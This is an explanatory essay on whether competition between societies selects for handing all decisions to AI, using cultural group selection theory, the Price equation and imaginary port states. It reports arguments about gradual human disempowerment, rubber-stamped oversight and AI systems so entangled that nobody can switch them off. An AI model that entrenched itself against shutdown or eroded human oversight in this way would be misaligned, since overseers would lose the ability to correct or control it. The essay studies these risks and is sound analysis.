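# Does competition between societies select for handing all decisions to AI?

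## What is cultural group selection, and what would it mean to hand all decisions to AI?

Cultural group selection is the spread of a socially learned trait because groups with it survive, grow, attract members or are imitated more than other groups. The trait can be a custom, a law, a technique or an institution. Anthropologists and biologists developed the theory mainly to explain why people cooperate in societies of millions of strangers. Charles Darwin sketched an early version in *The Descent of Man*, where he argued that a tribe whose members readily helped one another would defeat most other tribes. The same reasoning applies to any arrangement that makes one society do better than another, including letting artificial intelligence make decisions that people used to make.

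Two imaginary port states, Avel and Boren, lie on the same strait, have similar populations and compete for the same ships. Avel lets an AI system set harbour fees, choose which cargo to inspect, award public contracts and station the coastguard, all without an official's approval. Boren uses the same system all day, but its officials and ministers still make each of those decisions. Avel clears a ship in one hour and Boren in six. If shipping lines start to favour Avel, its revenue will grow, and Boren's government will have to copy Avel or accept a smaller share of the trade. If Avel's system makes a serious error that nobody catches, the ships may move to Boren instead. The question is whether this kind of rivalry, among many societies and over many years, would favour those that leave every decision to AI. Some researchers expect that it would, and that rivals will displace the societies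 that refuse.

### What the theory requires

Cultural group selection can happen only if groups differ in some trait, pass the difference on, and do better or worse because of it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017) combines these into two requirements, that groups have different "cultural states" and that some of those states spread between groups more than others. For the question about AI, the relevant groups are societies, meaning states and other self-governing populations with their own institutions.

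Avel and Boren differ in who decides. They pass the difference on through statutes, the training of new officials and long software contracts, so it outlasts the ministers who chose it. Whether it affects their success is harder to establish. Shipping companies might prefer Avel because its harbour is deeper, in which case delegation would accompany Avel's success without causing it. The process would also stall if Boren copied Avel within a month, because the two would no longer differ in who decides.

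Such cultural differences withstand migration better than genetic differences between neighbouring populations do. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* points to conformity, the habit of copying what most people nearby do, which can keep groups culturally distinct even while individuals move between them. For example, a customs clerk who leaves Boren for a job in Avel learns Avel's procedures.

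*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes an objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that culture lacks the kind of inheritance that selection needs. In his view, people learn from many neighbours and from their own surroundings at once, so a custom has no clear parent and no line of descent along which selection could build. The objection is strongest for skills and beliefs that people pick up informally. A statute on who may release a seized container has a text, a date and often a known foreign model, so its descent is easier to trace, though legislators also borrow from several countries at once.

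### Three ways for a trait to spread between groups

The most direct process is that some groups outlast or outgrow others. Lobster fishermen in Maine work in "harbor gangs", groups of roughly eight to fifty boats that defend unofficial fishing territories. Around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay, on grounds that crews from New Harbor and Round Pond were using. After years of hostility and cut trap lines, the upper-bay fishermen had turned the area into a mixed fishing ground. Waring and Acheson count this as natural selection at the level of groups, because a gang with aggressive habits expanded at its neighbours' expense. Between states, this kind of selection happens through conquest and faster population growth.

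Selective imitation, the copying of groups that seem to do better, can spread a practice without any group disappearing. British firms pioneered synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century, but by 1900 German companies dominated the world market, helped by university chemists and the first industrial research laboratories. British and American firms and governments later copied the German way of organising large-scale research. How well imitation works depends on what outsiders can see. Waring and Acheson contrast radio antennas, which any passing crew would notice on another gang's boats, with a good bookkeeping system. Neighbours might never copy the bookkeeping, in which case it would spread only if gangs without it failed. (They found no direct evidence that harbour gangs copied one another's territorial tactics, though they thought it extremely likely.) Some parts of delegation to AI are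 easy to see and others are not. Boren can time how fast Avel clears ships, but it may struggle to learn who in Avel can overrule the system, and if it copies Avel in a hurry, it could adopt the software without the safeguards.

People can also move to groups that offer them a better life, a process called selective migration. Many migrants leave countries with weak rule of law for countries with more dependable courts and public services. The destination country's institutions then govern more people and can draw on more workers and taxpayers, while the institutions of the country they left have fewer.

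Not all researchers divide cultural group selection in the same way. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) lists differential population growth, copying and direct contests such as war, but not migration. It separates direct contests from the rest because they are the only form in which the theory predicts that people will behave differently when a rival group is present.

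### Selection within groups and selection between groups

A trait can spread within a society without helping that society compete with others. Waring and Acheson illustrate this with a sports team. Players who compete with their own teammates find ways to stand out individually. When teams compete with each other, those whose players work together tend to win, and other teams and players copy their style.

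Suppose a freight company in Boren lets AI set its prices and schedules, undercuts another Boren company and takes its customers. Other companies follow. This is selection within groups, because delegation spreads by giving firms an advantage over others in the same society, whatever it does for Boren as a whole. Now suppose Boren's customs ministry hands cargo clearance to AI because ships are leaving for Avel. This is selection between groups, because delegation spreads through its effect on one whole society compared with another. Nobody has to intend the outcome. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that group-level selection ties each member's success to the group's and favours behaviour that helps the group, whether or not the members understand why.

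Selection between groups and selection within them can favor opposite outcomes. A company may gain by replacing its dispatchers even if the loss of their skills later harms the country, and officials may block a change that would help their country because they would lose their posts. Which kind of selection prevails depends partly on the share of a trait's variation that lies between groups rather than within them, which researchers write as F_ST.

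Actual policy tends to mix selection between societies with selection within them. The federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that can carry out a series of actions by themselves. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says the prime minister wants the government to lead the world in adopting such systems, which puts it in competition with other states. The original announcement in April 2026, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, says the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt them. A minister who moves quickly therefore gains an advantage over slower colleagues, which is selection within a single society.

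Delegation can also spread without pressure from a rival. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, said that because of its budget the department no longer has the staff or contract support to keep a person involved in AI tasks. A rise in delegated decisions is therefore poor evidence for either kind of selection until someone shows what caused it.

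Competition between groups can make people more willing to sacrifice for their own group. In a pilot experiment, Rebers and Koopmans put Dutch students into groups of six and gave each student €2 to keep or pay into a group account. Each €2 contribution earned 60 cents for each of the six members, so the contributor lost €1.40 while the group as a whole gained €1.60. In two versions without a rival group, 38% and 36% of the students contributed. When two groups competed for shares of a €43.20 bonus, 70% did. The samples were small, with 28 to 30 students in each version. Each student made only one choice, so the experiment tested how people react to rivalry but not how a custom spreads over time.

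In the competitive game, each student earned €3.60 if all twelve contributed but €5.60 if nobody did, because the bonus was fixed and one group could gain only what the other lost. Competition between groups can therefore favour a trait that leaves every group worse off. Avel and Boren could both hand over their decisions, keep the same shares of the ships, and take on whatever risks delegation carries.

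### A scale of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that takes effect without a person choosing or approving it. Engineers have long graded how much they leave to machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels that regulators and carmakers use for self-driving cars, to recent scales for AI agents. A four-step scale is enough for a question about whole societies, and the table applies it to a suspicious container in a port.

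| Step | What happens to the container | Is it delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | The system flags the container, and an officer decides what to do | No |
| AI acts after approval | The system drafts a seizure order, which takes effect when an officer signs it | No |
| AI acts and people can reverse it | The system seizes the container at once, and an officer, court or minister can release it | Yes |
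| AI acts and nobody can reverse it | The system seizes the container, and no person can release it or take the power to seize away from the system | Yes |

The formal rule and the actual practice can be on different steps. If an officer signs four hundred orders a day without reading them, the port has moved from approval to delegation without changing a law. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, list such "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents that need a person's approval only at certain points. At the other end of the scale, some actions cannot be reversed even where people keep full authority over the system that took them. A court can return a container, for example, but it cannot undo a missile strike.

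Feng and colleagues grade agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user of their most autonomous agent is an observer, who can read its activity logs and shut off everything it is doing with an emergency switch, but cannot steer it. This agent stops short of the last step in the table because people can still end its power to act, although the switch cannot undo what the agent has already done.

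Maximal delegation means handing every decision in a society to AI, including the highest political, military and economic ones. It also covers decisions to overrule an AI system, switch it off or change the law that gave it authority, so no person retains the power to take any decision back. A society that delegates 99% of its decisions but keeps the off-switch and the right to change the law has not delegated maximally.

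A society can use AI heavily without delegating decisions to it. Boren's officials consult their system all day and delegate nothing. Will reports that an official at the US State Department estimates that the chatbot StateChat saves staff about two hours a week each, and a tool can save that time by drafting and summarising while people go on deciding. A more capable system doesn't force a society to delegate more, either. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that runs calculations unsupervised in the background has a great deal. Two societies with identical AI can therefore differ in how much they delegate, and cultural group selection requires lasting differences of this kind.

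It also makes public targets hard to interpret. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister describing AI as something that "analyses, decides, executes". An official, Huda Al Hashimi, gave the motto as "Human leads, AI enables" in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Both descriptions could be true of different services under the same plan, because the 50% target counts services and processes, and an agent that drafts a licence for an official to sign would presumably count towards it as much as one that issues the licence. Government leaders still make the highest decisions. According to Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, the cabinet approved the programme's strategy in late November 2026, and under the framework it adopted in May, ministers and agency heads lead the teams that carry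 it out.

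## Why do some researchers expect competition to reward delegation to AI?

A government that distrusts AI can still hand decisions to it if it expects to lose trade, territory or influence to governments that already have. Several researchers think this pressure will become hard to resist as AI improves. Competition between societies will favor such delegation only if four conditions hold. First, AI must make decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people do. Second, removing the people who check or approve its decisions must bring a net gain. Third, that gain must reach the whole society. Fourth, societies that refuse to remove them must then shrink or copy their rivals.

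### How people might give up oversight

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, tells a hypothetical story in which companies and countries hand decisions to AI in small steps. Companies first give AI simple tasks such as writing emails, and people check the results carefully. After months or years without finding anything to correct, they stop checking, because checking costs money. Their instructions also become vaguer. After a year of getting good advertisements from detailed descriptions, a company can simply ask its AI for a new campaign based on past successes. To let AI carry out such open-ended requests, companies give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AI makes the strategic decisions now made by chief executives and politicians, and the companies and countries that resisted lose ground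 to those that went along.

Speed is part of the reason. When AI works faster than people, a person's approval can become the slowest part of a process. Microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, and Hendrycks calculates that an AI thinking at that pace would have the equivalent of 11 days for every second a person takes. This overstates the gap, because an AI model needs a vast number of processor operations to produce one answer, but the argument doesn't depend on a gap that large.

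Groups with varied members often decide better than groups of similar ones, because their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. Hendrycks accepts that this may favour mixed teams of people and AI at first, but he expects the benefit to disappear once AI is better at every kind of thinking, just as a jury of adults would gain nothing by adding toddlers. He applies the same reasoning to group selection, arguing that groups of people and AIs will not outcompete groups of AIs alone unless the people contribute something. In Boren, an official who can overrule the port's system is worth keeping as long as the errors she corrects would do more harm than the errors she introduces and the delays she causes.

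In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues likewise expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind firms without it. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as opposed to a sudden AI takeover. They give three reasons for states to replace people with AI: competition with other states, more efficient administration, and greater control.

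Of the reasons a state might delegate decisions to AI, only competition with other states involves selection between groups. Even if Boren had no neighbours, its pensions office might let AI decide claims to save on salaries, and its president might put AI in charge of the police because, unlike officers, it would never refuse an order. The pensions office's savings could still help Boren compete with other states, since it could spend them on its harbour or navy. The president's motive is harder to link to that competition, because an arrangement that keeps a president in office can also make the country poorer.

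David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, restated the argument in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects states that let people participate meaningfully in government to be at a competitive disadvantage. In his scenario, most citizens have no job and live on payments from the state. Politics becomes their main way to raise their income, so many of them become full-time activists, and government policy keeps changing as different campaigns win. A state that shut its citizens out of politics would avoid this instability.

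He also thinks social norms would push in the same direction. Once machines performed surgery more safely than people, a hospital that put a human surgeon in charge would seem to be needlessly risking its patients' lives. People could therefore lose control of important decisions even in a society that cared about them and wanted them to keep their influence.

Duvenaud's point about politics is an argument against sharing power with citizens, which is different from an argument for giving all power to AI. A dictator who commands an automated army and ignores public opinion has disempowered almost everyone but still makes the highest decisions. If competition favoured such states, democracy would be in serious trouble, but those states would still not have handed all decisions to AI.

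### Can a society refuse a technology that works?

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied this question earlier as an academic. He disagreed with the "constructivists", historians and sociologists who explain technology through the ideas and decisions of particular people. Some of them think it is harmful to call technology inevitable, because doing so discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Constructivists liked to say that technology only opens a door. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed that it opens a door but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

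The mechanism applies to any technology. A society needs resources to maintain its way of life, so it has to compete economically, and for most of history it also had to survive an occasional war. If one society gains an advantage from a new technology, the others must adopt it or gradually lose resources to that society. Even rare wars can have this effect, because leaders try to predict who would win. Dafoe compares these predictions to wind tunnel tests, which let engineers reject a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane.

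Dafoe's thesis concerns whole societies over long periods, and leaves individuals and small groups a good deal of freedom in the meantime. It requires that the technology give some society a real advantage, and that this society can put pressure on the others. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that countries now share much more of a global culture, both of which could change how selection between societies works. He still sees pressure in domestic politics, where a warning about falling behind an adversary can motivate reform.

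Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. He promised to return in a year with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, and Japan sent people to the West to learn its industrial methods. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a state on the Asian steppe could not have neglected its defences for so long.

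The case is good evidence that rivalry can end a society's refusal to adopt a technology, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Dafoe looked for a society that had defied the pressure, and says that few examples are as clear. Japan also held out for about two hundred years. When it gave in, it copied foreign ships, weapons and factories but decided for itself who would govern. Boren could likewise respond to Avel by buying better AI and keeping its ministers in charge of it.

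In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that states adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, so competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. This competition strengthens or weakens with the structure of the international system. However, they study the use of technology, which need not involve delegation.

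### A weaker check on harmful cultures

So far, competition between societies looks like a threat to human control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it has also protected people. Communities whose customs ruined their own members tended to do worse than their neighbours, and they either changed or disappeared. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, believed in neither violence nor sex. (A crusade and the Inquisition did more to end the sect than a shortage of children.)

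This check works because a community needs its members to grow food, do other work and fight wars, so a custom that harms them also weakens the community. Suppose a new custom makes Avel's people a tenth less productive. If they produce nine-tenths of Avel's output, that output falls by 9%, and Boren gains on Avel. If AI produces nine-tenths, output falls by only 1%, and slightly better harbour software might make up the loss. Avel could then keep the custom indefinitely and remain as rich and well armed as its rivals.

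In this way, delegation could remove a penalty it would otherwise face. If AI ran Avel's schools, courts and newspapers in a way that made people miserable, Avel's trade and defence might hardly suffer. Competition would still select between societies, but it would no longer favour the ones that are good for their people. Duvenaud adds that AI agents talking mainly to one another could develop their own norms, with no particular reason for those norms to suit people.

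He also says that the check is already much weaker than it used to be, because societies are richer and increasingly share one global culture. But if wealth allows a society with harmful customs to survive, it should also allow a society to survive while it delegates less than its rivals. And if societies are becoming more alike, selection has fewer differences to act on. So one cannot expect these changes to stop rivalry from punishing the effects of delegation but still leave it strong enough to force every society to delegate.

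The argument is more consistent if it relies only on AI replacing human work. Rivalry between states could then stay as intense as ever, because only what it rewards would change. A state's power would depend on its machines, and the condition of its people would make little difference to whether it won.

### The objection from foresight

Hendrycks also expects selection to act on the AI systems themselves. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which closely resemble those for cultural group selection. AI systems meet all three, because they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers prefer some to others. He concludes that the most influential systems will tend to be selfish, by which he means they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything.

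In one of his examples, one system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be very disruptive. The second is more likely to remain in use. Over many rounds of such selection, a society could end up with systems that nobody can remove, even if its parliament never voted to give up the ability to switch them off.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because breeders do not let aggressive ones reproduce. They see AI as domesticated in the same sense as long as people decide which systems to build, copy and release. Most developers, customers and regulators want obedient systems. Competition need not make a technology more dangerous either. Airlines compete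 fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety.

Friederich's co-author Boudry extends this reply to rival states in his own essay, *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Governments want powerful AI, but he argues that even hostile ones have no use for AI that might turn against them. A state may build a robot that kills whomever the state chooses, but not one that kills its maker for getting in the way.

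Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Armies may deliberately select lethal systems, just as some breeders select vicious dogs. AI is also harder to regulate than a reactor or an aeroplane, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its inner workings poorly. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources, they would share Hendrycks's fears. Their test is who controls the reproduction of AI systems, and it will become harder to apply as AI does more AI development.

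Boudry and Friederich's argument against expecting selfish AI is less reassuring about dependence on AI. A careful developer can look for selfish behaviour and remove it. But dependence can grow out of choices that each seemed sensible, since customers like a system that fits closely into their work, and that close fit makes the system hard to remove. Boudry and Friederich mention that plant breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, even though they too had foresight.

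More importantly, the objection disputes only the step from competition to selfish AI, not the main claim about delegation. Companies and governments could hand over their decisions to perfectly obedient systems, and obedience would probably make them more willing to. Foresight can also speed up delegation. Boren's ministers might foresee a disaster and insist on keeping the off-switch, or foresee the ships leaving for Avel and drop their approvals a year early. In Dafoe's wind tunnel analogy, foresight lets the pressure of rivalry change a society before it suffers any defeat.

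Leaders who foresee the effects of delegating to AI limit it when they expect it to harm their own society, or when they can agree with rivals to limit it together. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle he fears. Duvenaud hopes that trustworthy AI advisers will help people see what is happening and coordinate, but notes that people can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. He is unsure whether better coordination will outweigh stronger competition.

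The two philosophers also classify the rise and fall of empires as a marginal kind of Darwinian evolution, because empires grow and shrink without producing distinct offspring. They think natural selection weakens, too, when innovations pass freely between lineages. But cultural group selection can work through copying, so Avel's arrangements could take over the region even if the process barely resembled biological evolution.

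### Claims that still need evidence

Hendrycks supports his prediction about companies and countries with a story, and Kulveit and colleagues support theirs mainly by reasoning about incentives. Both accounts are plausible, but they depend on facts about societies that have to be measured.

One question is whether delegation makes a whole society more successful. Gains to individual firms are poor evidence of this, since they can come at the expense of other firms in the same country. The relevant measure is the growth advantage, which is the yearly growth rate of a society that delegates minus that of a society that doesn't. It has to include losses from accidents, unemployment and unrest, which may never fall on the firm that saved money by delegating.

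Another question is whether a society would lose much by keeping the last few decisions in human hands. Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that once companies had rebuilt their offices and factories around AI, a person would only slow the work down and add errors. This is plausible for a port that releases hundreds of containers a day. But a parliament's power to change the constitution may go unused for decades without delaying anything. Decisions about missile defence are also rare, but a delay of a few minutes in making them could be disastrous. Competition would favour maximal delegation only if giving up these final powers brought a further advantage beyond that of delegating routine work.

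It is also uncertain what happens to societies that fall behind. A firm that loses money for long enough goes bankrupt, but a state can grow more slowly than its neighbours for generations and remain independent. If it does copy them, it may copy only what it can see or what it likes. The argument's conclusion follows only if Boren disappears, or copies both Avel's software and Avel's decision to let nobody overrule it.

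## When can selection between groups overrule selection within them?

A custom that helps a society compete can still die out there if people who ignore it do better than neighbours who keep it. Suppose Boren's economy is safer when a person at each company approves large payments. Any one company could still save money by dropping its own approvals and relying on the others' caution. Competition among Boren's companies would then work against approvals, even though competition with Avel would favour them. Which prevails depends on how much approvals benefit Boren, how much they cost each company and how much the societies differ.

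### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits evolutionary change into a part between groups and a part within them. To apply it here, give each company a score x of 1 if it keeps its approvals and 0 if it doesn't. Let w stand for the company's success, meaning how many companies carry on its practice in the next period. The Price equation is then:

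w̄ Δx̄ = cov(w_g, x_g) + E[cov(w_i, x_i)]

On the left, w̄ is average success and Δx̄ is the change in the share of companies with approvals. The term cov(w_g, x_g) is positive if societies with more approvals do better than others. The term E[cov(w_i, x_i)] compares companies within each society and averages the result over all societies. It is negative if approvals put a company at a disadvantage within its society.

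If the effects are proportional, each covariance equals a slope multiplied by a variance. Let B be the average success of a society where every company has approvals, minus that of a society where none does. Let C be the amount by which a company with approvals falls behind a company without them in the same society. The equation becomes:

w̄ Δx̄ = B × (variance between societies) − C × (variance within societies)

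Dividing by the total variance turns the two variances into F_ST and 1 − F_ST. Approvals therefore spread when:

B / C > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

If F_ST is 0.01, the societies are nearly alike, and B must be more than 99 times C. B must be more than 11.5 times C if F_ST is 0.08, but only 0.67 times C if F_ST is 0.6. A small increase in F_ST lowers the required ratio of B to C most when F_ST is low.

Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives the inequality from a 2009 paper by Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath, where B is the rise in a group's average success as altruists become more common. B is a net benefit, because that average already includes the altruists' losses. Beheim and Bell's *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) starts from the gross benefit b and reaches the condition F_ST > C/b. The two conditions are equivalent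 because b = B + C.

In Rebers and Koopmans's experiment with Dutch students, each member of a group without a rival received €3.60 if all six contributed their €2, a net benefit (B) of €1.60. A student who kept the money finished €2 (C) ahead of a contributor in the same group. B/C was therefore 0.8, and if people copied whoever earned more, contributing would spread only if more than 56% of the variation in this behaviour lay between groups (F_ST > 0.56).

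Selection between groups can outweigh selection within them even when a custom is a disadvantage in every group. Suppose companies with approvals grow 1 percentage point a year slower than local rivals without them, but a society where every company has approvals grows 2 points faster than one where none does. A society's growth advantage from dropping approvals is then −2 points. Avel and Boren have the same number of companies. The table gives growth in percentage points relative to a company in a society with no approvals.

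| | Share of companies with approvals | Growth with approvals | Growth without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boren | 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Avel | 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both societies together | 50% | 1.46 | 0.54 |

In both Boren and Avel, companies without approvals grow a point faster than companies with them. Over both societies, companies with approvals still grow faster on average, because most of them are in Boren and benefit from the caution of the companies around them. F_ST is 0.64 in this example. If the shares were 60% and 40% instead, F_ST would be 0.04, and approvals would decline because B would have to exceed 24 points for them to spread.

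The inequality describes only one moment. Inside Boren, companies without approvals keep gaining on those that have them, so approvals could spread for some years and then disappear. Approvals last only if something stops Boren's companies from dropping them.

### How much do societies differ?

Neighbouring nations differ far more in culture than in genes. Khan reports that, at the median F_ST values in the 2009 paper, B must exceed 14.15 times C for a cultural trait and 311.5 times C for a genetic one. The paper took its cultural data from the World Values Survey. The table adds the thresholds implied by F_ST values calculated from other opinion surveys.

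| Groups | Subject of the survey | F_ST | B/C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudis and Lebanese | Role of clergy in politics | 0.612 | 0.63 |
| Saudis and Lebanese | Women's right to work outside the home | 0.591 | 0.69 |
| Californians close to the Tea Party and those with no tie to it | Taxes, unions, immigrants, education | 0.421 | 1.4 |
| Five Afghan ethnic groups | The US, NATO and Osama bin Laden | 0.065 | 14 |
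| Four Pakistani provinces | A larger role for sharia law | 0.041 | 23 |
| Democrats and Republicans in Georgia, US | Spending on AIDS in Africa | 0.008 | 124 |

A custom that differed between two countries as much as opinion on the role of clergy differs between Saudis and Lebanese could spread even if its net benefit were smaller than its cost to individuals. But most of these comparisons are between groups in the same country, and all concern opinions, which can differ from practice. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) describes the Mukogodo, whose stated norm is to prefer sons, although parents invest more in their daughters. Similarly, a poll on whether people should control AI would not reliably show how many companies let it act alone.

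Laws can make societies differ more than opinions do. If Boren requires a person to approve every large payment, Avel forbids such delays, and companies in both obey, all the variation lies between the two societies. F_ST is then 1, and any positive B is enough. But Boren's companies still bear the cost of complying, which gives them a reason to evade the law or lobby against it. If they succeed, F_ST falls and the threshold for B rises.

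Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, recorded the norms of 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan herding peoples, and how willing these people were to cooperate with outsiders. They were more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture resembled their own. The theory that competition between culturally different groups shaped norms of cooperation predicts this result, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that people find it easier to deal with strangers whose behaviour they can predict.

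### Four possible effects of delegation

B and C measure success in competition, which can differ from welfare. If "helps" and "harms" refer to competitive success, delegation can have four combinations of effects.

| | Delegation helps the society | Delegation harms the society |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegation helps the adopter** | Selection within and between societies both favour delegation. No threshold applies. | Restraint is costly to the adopter and good for the society. It spreads only if B/C passes the threshold. |
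| **Delegation harms the adopter** | Delegation is costly to the adopter and good for the society. It spreads only if B/C passes the threshold. | Selection within and between societies both favour restraint. No threshold applies. |

Hendrycks expects delegating decisions to AI to help both those who delegate and their society. If he is right, F_ST affects how quickly selection between societies works but not its direction. Delegation would also spread within each society even if it had no foreign rivals.

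Delegation could instead help each company and harm the country. If most of Boren's companies let the same AI system manage their cash, one error could stop payments across the whole economy, even though each company had made a sensible choice for itself. Companies that kept their approvals would then also benefit those that did not. If F_ST were low, delegation could take over in every society even though each society would compete better without it.

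Delegation can harm the officials who adopt it, by costing them their posts, even if it helps their country. Governments can change this by changing the rewards, as the UAE plans to do for its ministers. A government could also discourage delegation by fining companies whose AI pays out large sums without approval. If the fine exceeded the savings from delegating, restraint would be more profitable, and no threshold would apply.

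The disagreement over delegation is therefore mostly about whether it helps or harms the organization that delegates and the society it belongs to, and the answer may vary by decision. Letting AI clear ships could help both a port and its country, while giving AI command of a missile force might harm both the force and its country. A president who gives AI the final word loses personal power, whatever the state gains. But each society has only one president, so there is no variation within the society for selection to act on. The obstacle to delegation is the president's unwillingness, which the Price equation doesn't describe.

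### Equilibrium selection

So far B and C have been fixed amounts, but a custom's payoff often depends on how many other people follow it. Two societies can then have opposite customs, each stable where it is common. Suppose Boren's banks refuse to serve companies whose AI moves money without approval, and shun any bank that does serve them. Every company in Boren then does better by requiring approval. In Avel, suppliers expect payment within seconds and drop slower customers, so companies there do better without it.

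Equilibrium selection is competition between societies that have settled on different stable customs. The better custom doesn't have to overcome selection within its own society, because people there already do best by following it. Competition only has to determine which society grows, survives or attracts imitators. Smith reports that Robert Boyd, one of the theory's founders, now says the theory is about this kind of competition and not about the evolution of individual sacrifice.

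Boyd and Richerson argue that punishment can keep any behaviour going, good or bad, as long as being punished is worse than complying. Punishment could therefore keep Avel's companies rushing to delegate even though this harms them all, or keep Boren's companies doing pointless paperwork.

Customs can also be stable without punishment, as in the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters who pursue a stag together each gain 5. A hunter who goes after a hare gains 2 whatever the other does, and one who pursues a stag alone gains nothing. Hunting stags therefore gains a hunter more on average once more than two-fifths of local hunters do it.

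Beheim and Bell extend the game to many groups. Stag hunting spreads when F_ST > (k − x) / (1 − x), where k is that critical share, here 0.4, and x is the share of all people who hunt stags. When almost nobody hunts stags, F_ST must exceed 0.4, so that the few who do are concentrated in the same groups. When 20% of people hunt them, F_ST need only exceed 0.25, and above 40% the custom spreads at any F_ST. Unlike in the original inequality, the F_ST required depends on how common the custom already is.

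Delegating decisions to AI and requiring human approval could each be like hunting the stag in a stag hunt, which succeeds only if others join in. Fully automated trade may bring large gains only if ports, banks and shipping companies all delegate, in which case a cluster of delegating societies could gain an advantage that isolated adopters lack. Human approval could work the same way if having a person answerable for a contract is useful only when the other party has one too.

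AI and people could also complement each other. In one of Beheim and Bell's games, two players earn 6 each if they choose different strategies, 5 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. A group in which 80% choose A and 20% choose B averages 5.2, more than a group in which everyone chooses the same strategy. If A were delegation and B human decision-making, competition would favour societies that delegated a great deal but kept some decisions with people. This game would no longer apply if people stopped contributing anything, as Hendrycks predicts they will.

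F_ST matters less to a custom's success when people merely need to match one another or when different strategies complement each other. Beheim and Bell find that a higher F_ST can slow the spread of a better custom in these cases. Their model still assumes that benefits rise linearly with the share of people who follow a custom. Without that assumption, F_ST alone no longer describes the relevant differences between groups. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) derives a condition for nonlinear benefits and finds that altruism that starts out rare can sometimes spread in groups whose members are only modestly related. Delegation to AI could easily have nonlinear effects. A faulty system might be a nuisance if one company in ten used it but could bring the economy to a halt if nine in ten did.

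### What keeps societies different?

Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues doubt that culture makes it easier for cooperation to evolve, and in some of their models culture makes it harder. In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (2010), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that the two camps make different assumptions about how fast people learn. Groups stay different if people adjust to local payoffs faster than ideas arrive from outside, but blend if outside ideas arrive faster.

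Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people. Half of the groups began with one custom and half with another, and each custom gave higher payoffs where it was common. In every round, people compared their payoff with someone else's and tended to switch customs if the other person was doing better. That person came from another group 2% of the time. When the tendency to switch was weak, as in Lehmann's models, relatedness (which is roughly the same as F_ST for groups of this size) fell to about 0.2. When the tendency was strong, relatedness settled at about 0.8. In the original inequality, these values would give thresholds of 4 and 0.25.

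The disagreement is much larger when groups are large. With weak learning, groups differ mainly by chance, and chance matters less in a large group. Lehmann's formula gives a relatedness of only about 0.0025 for groups of 10,000 with the same 2% of outside contact. Populations of millions would be almost identical to one another. With strong learning, group size makes little difference, because local payoffs keep leading people to return to the local custom.

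The same pull can stop a better custom from spreading. In the strong-learning model, a beneficial custom that is common in one group may stay there indefinitely, because outsiders who copy it do badly in their own groups. Boyd and colleagues found two ways the custom can still spread. If groups without it are more likely to collapse, people from surviving groups can take over their territory. In a simulation with 50 groups of 1,000, where groups without the custom had a 1.5% chance of collapse each year, the custom spread from a single group. It can also spread if people copy only from a few neighbouring groups, since enough of them may then switch at once for the custom to take hold in their own group.

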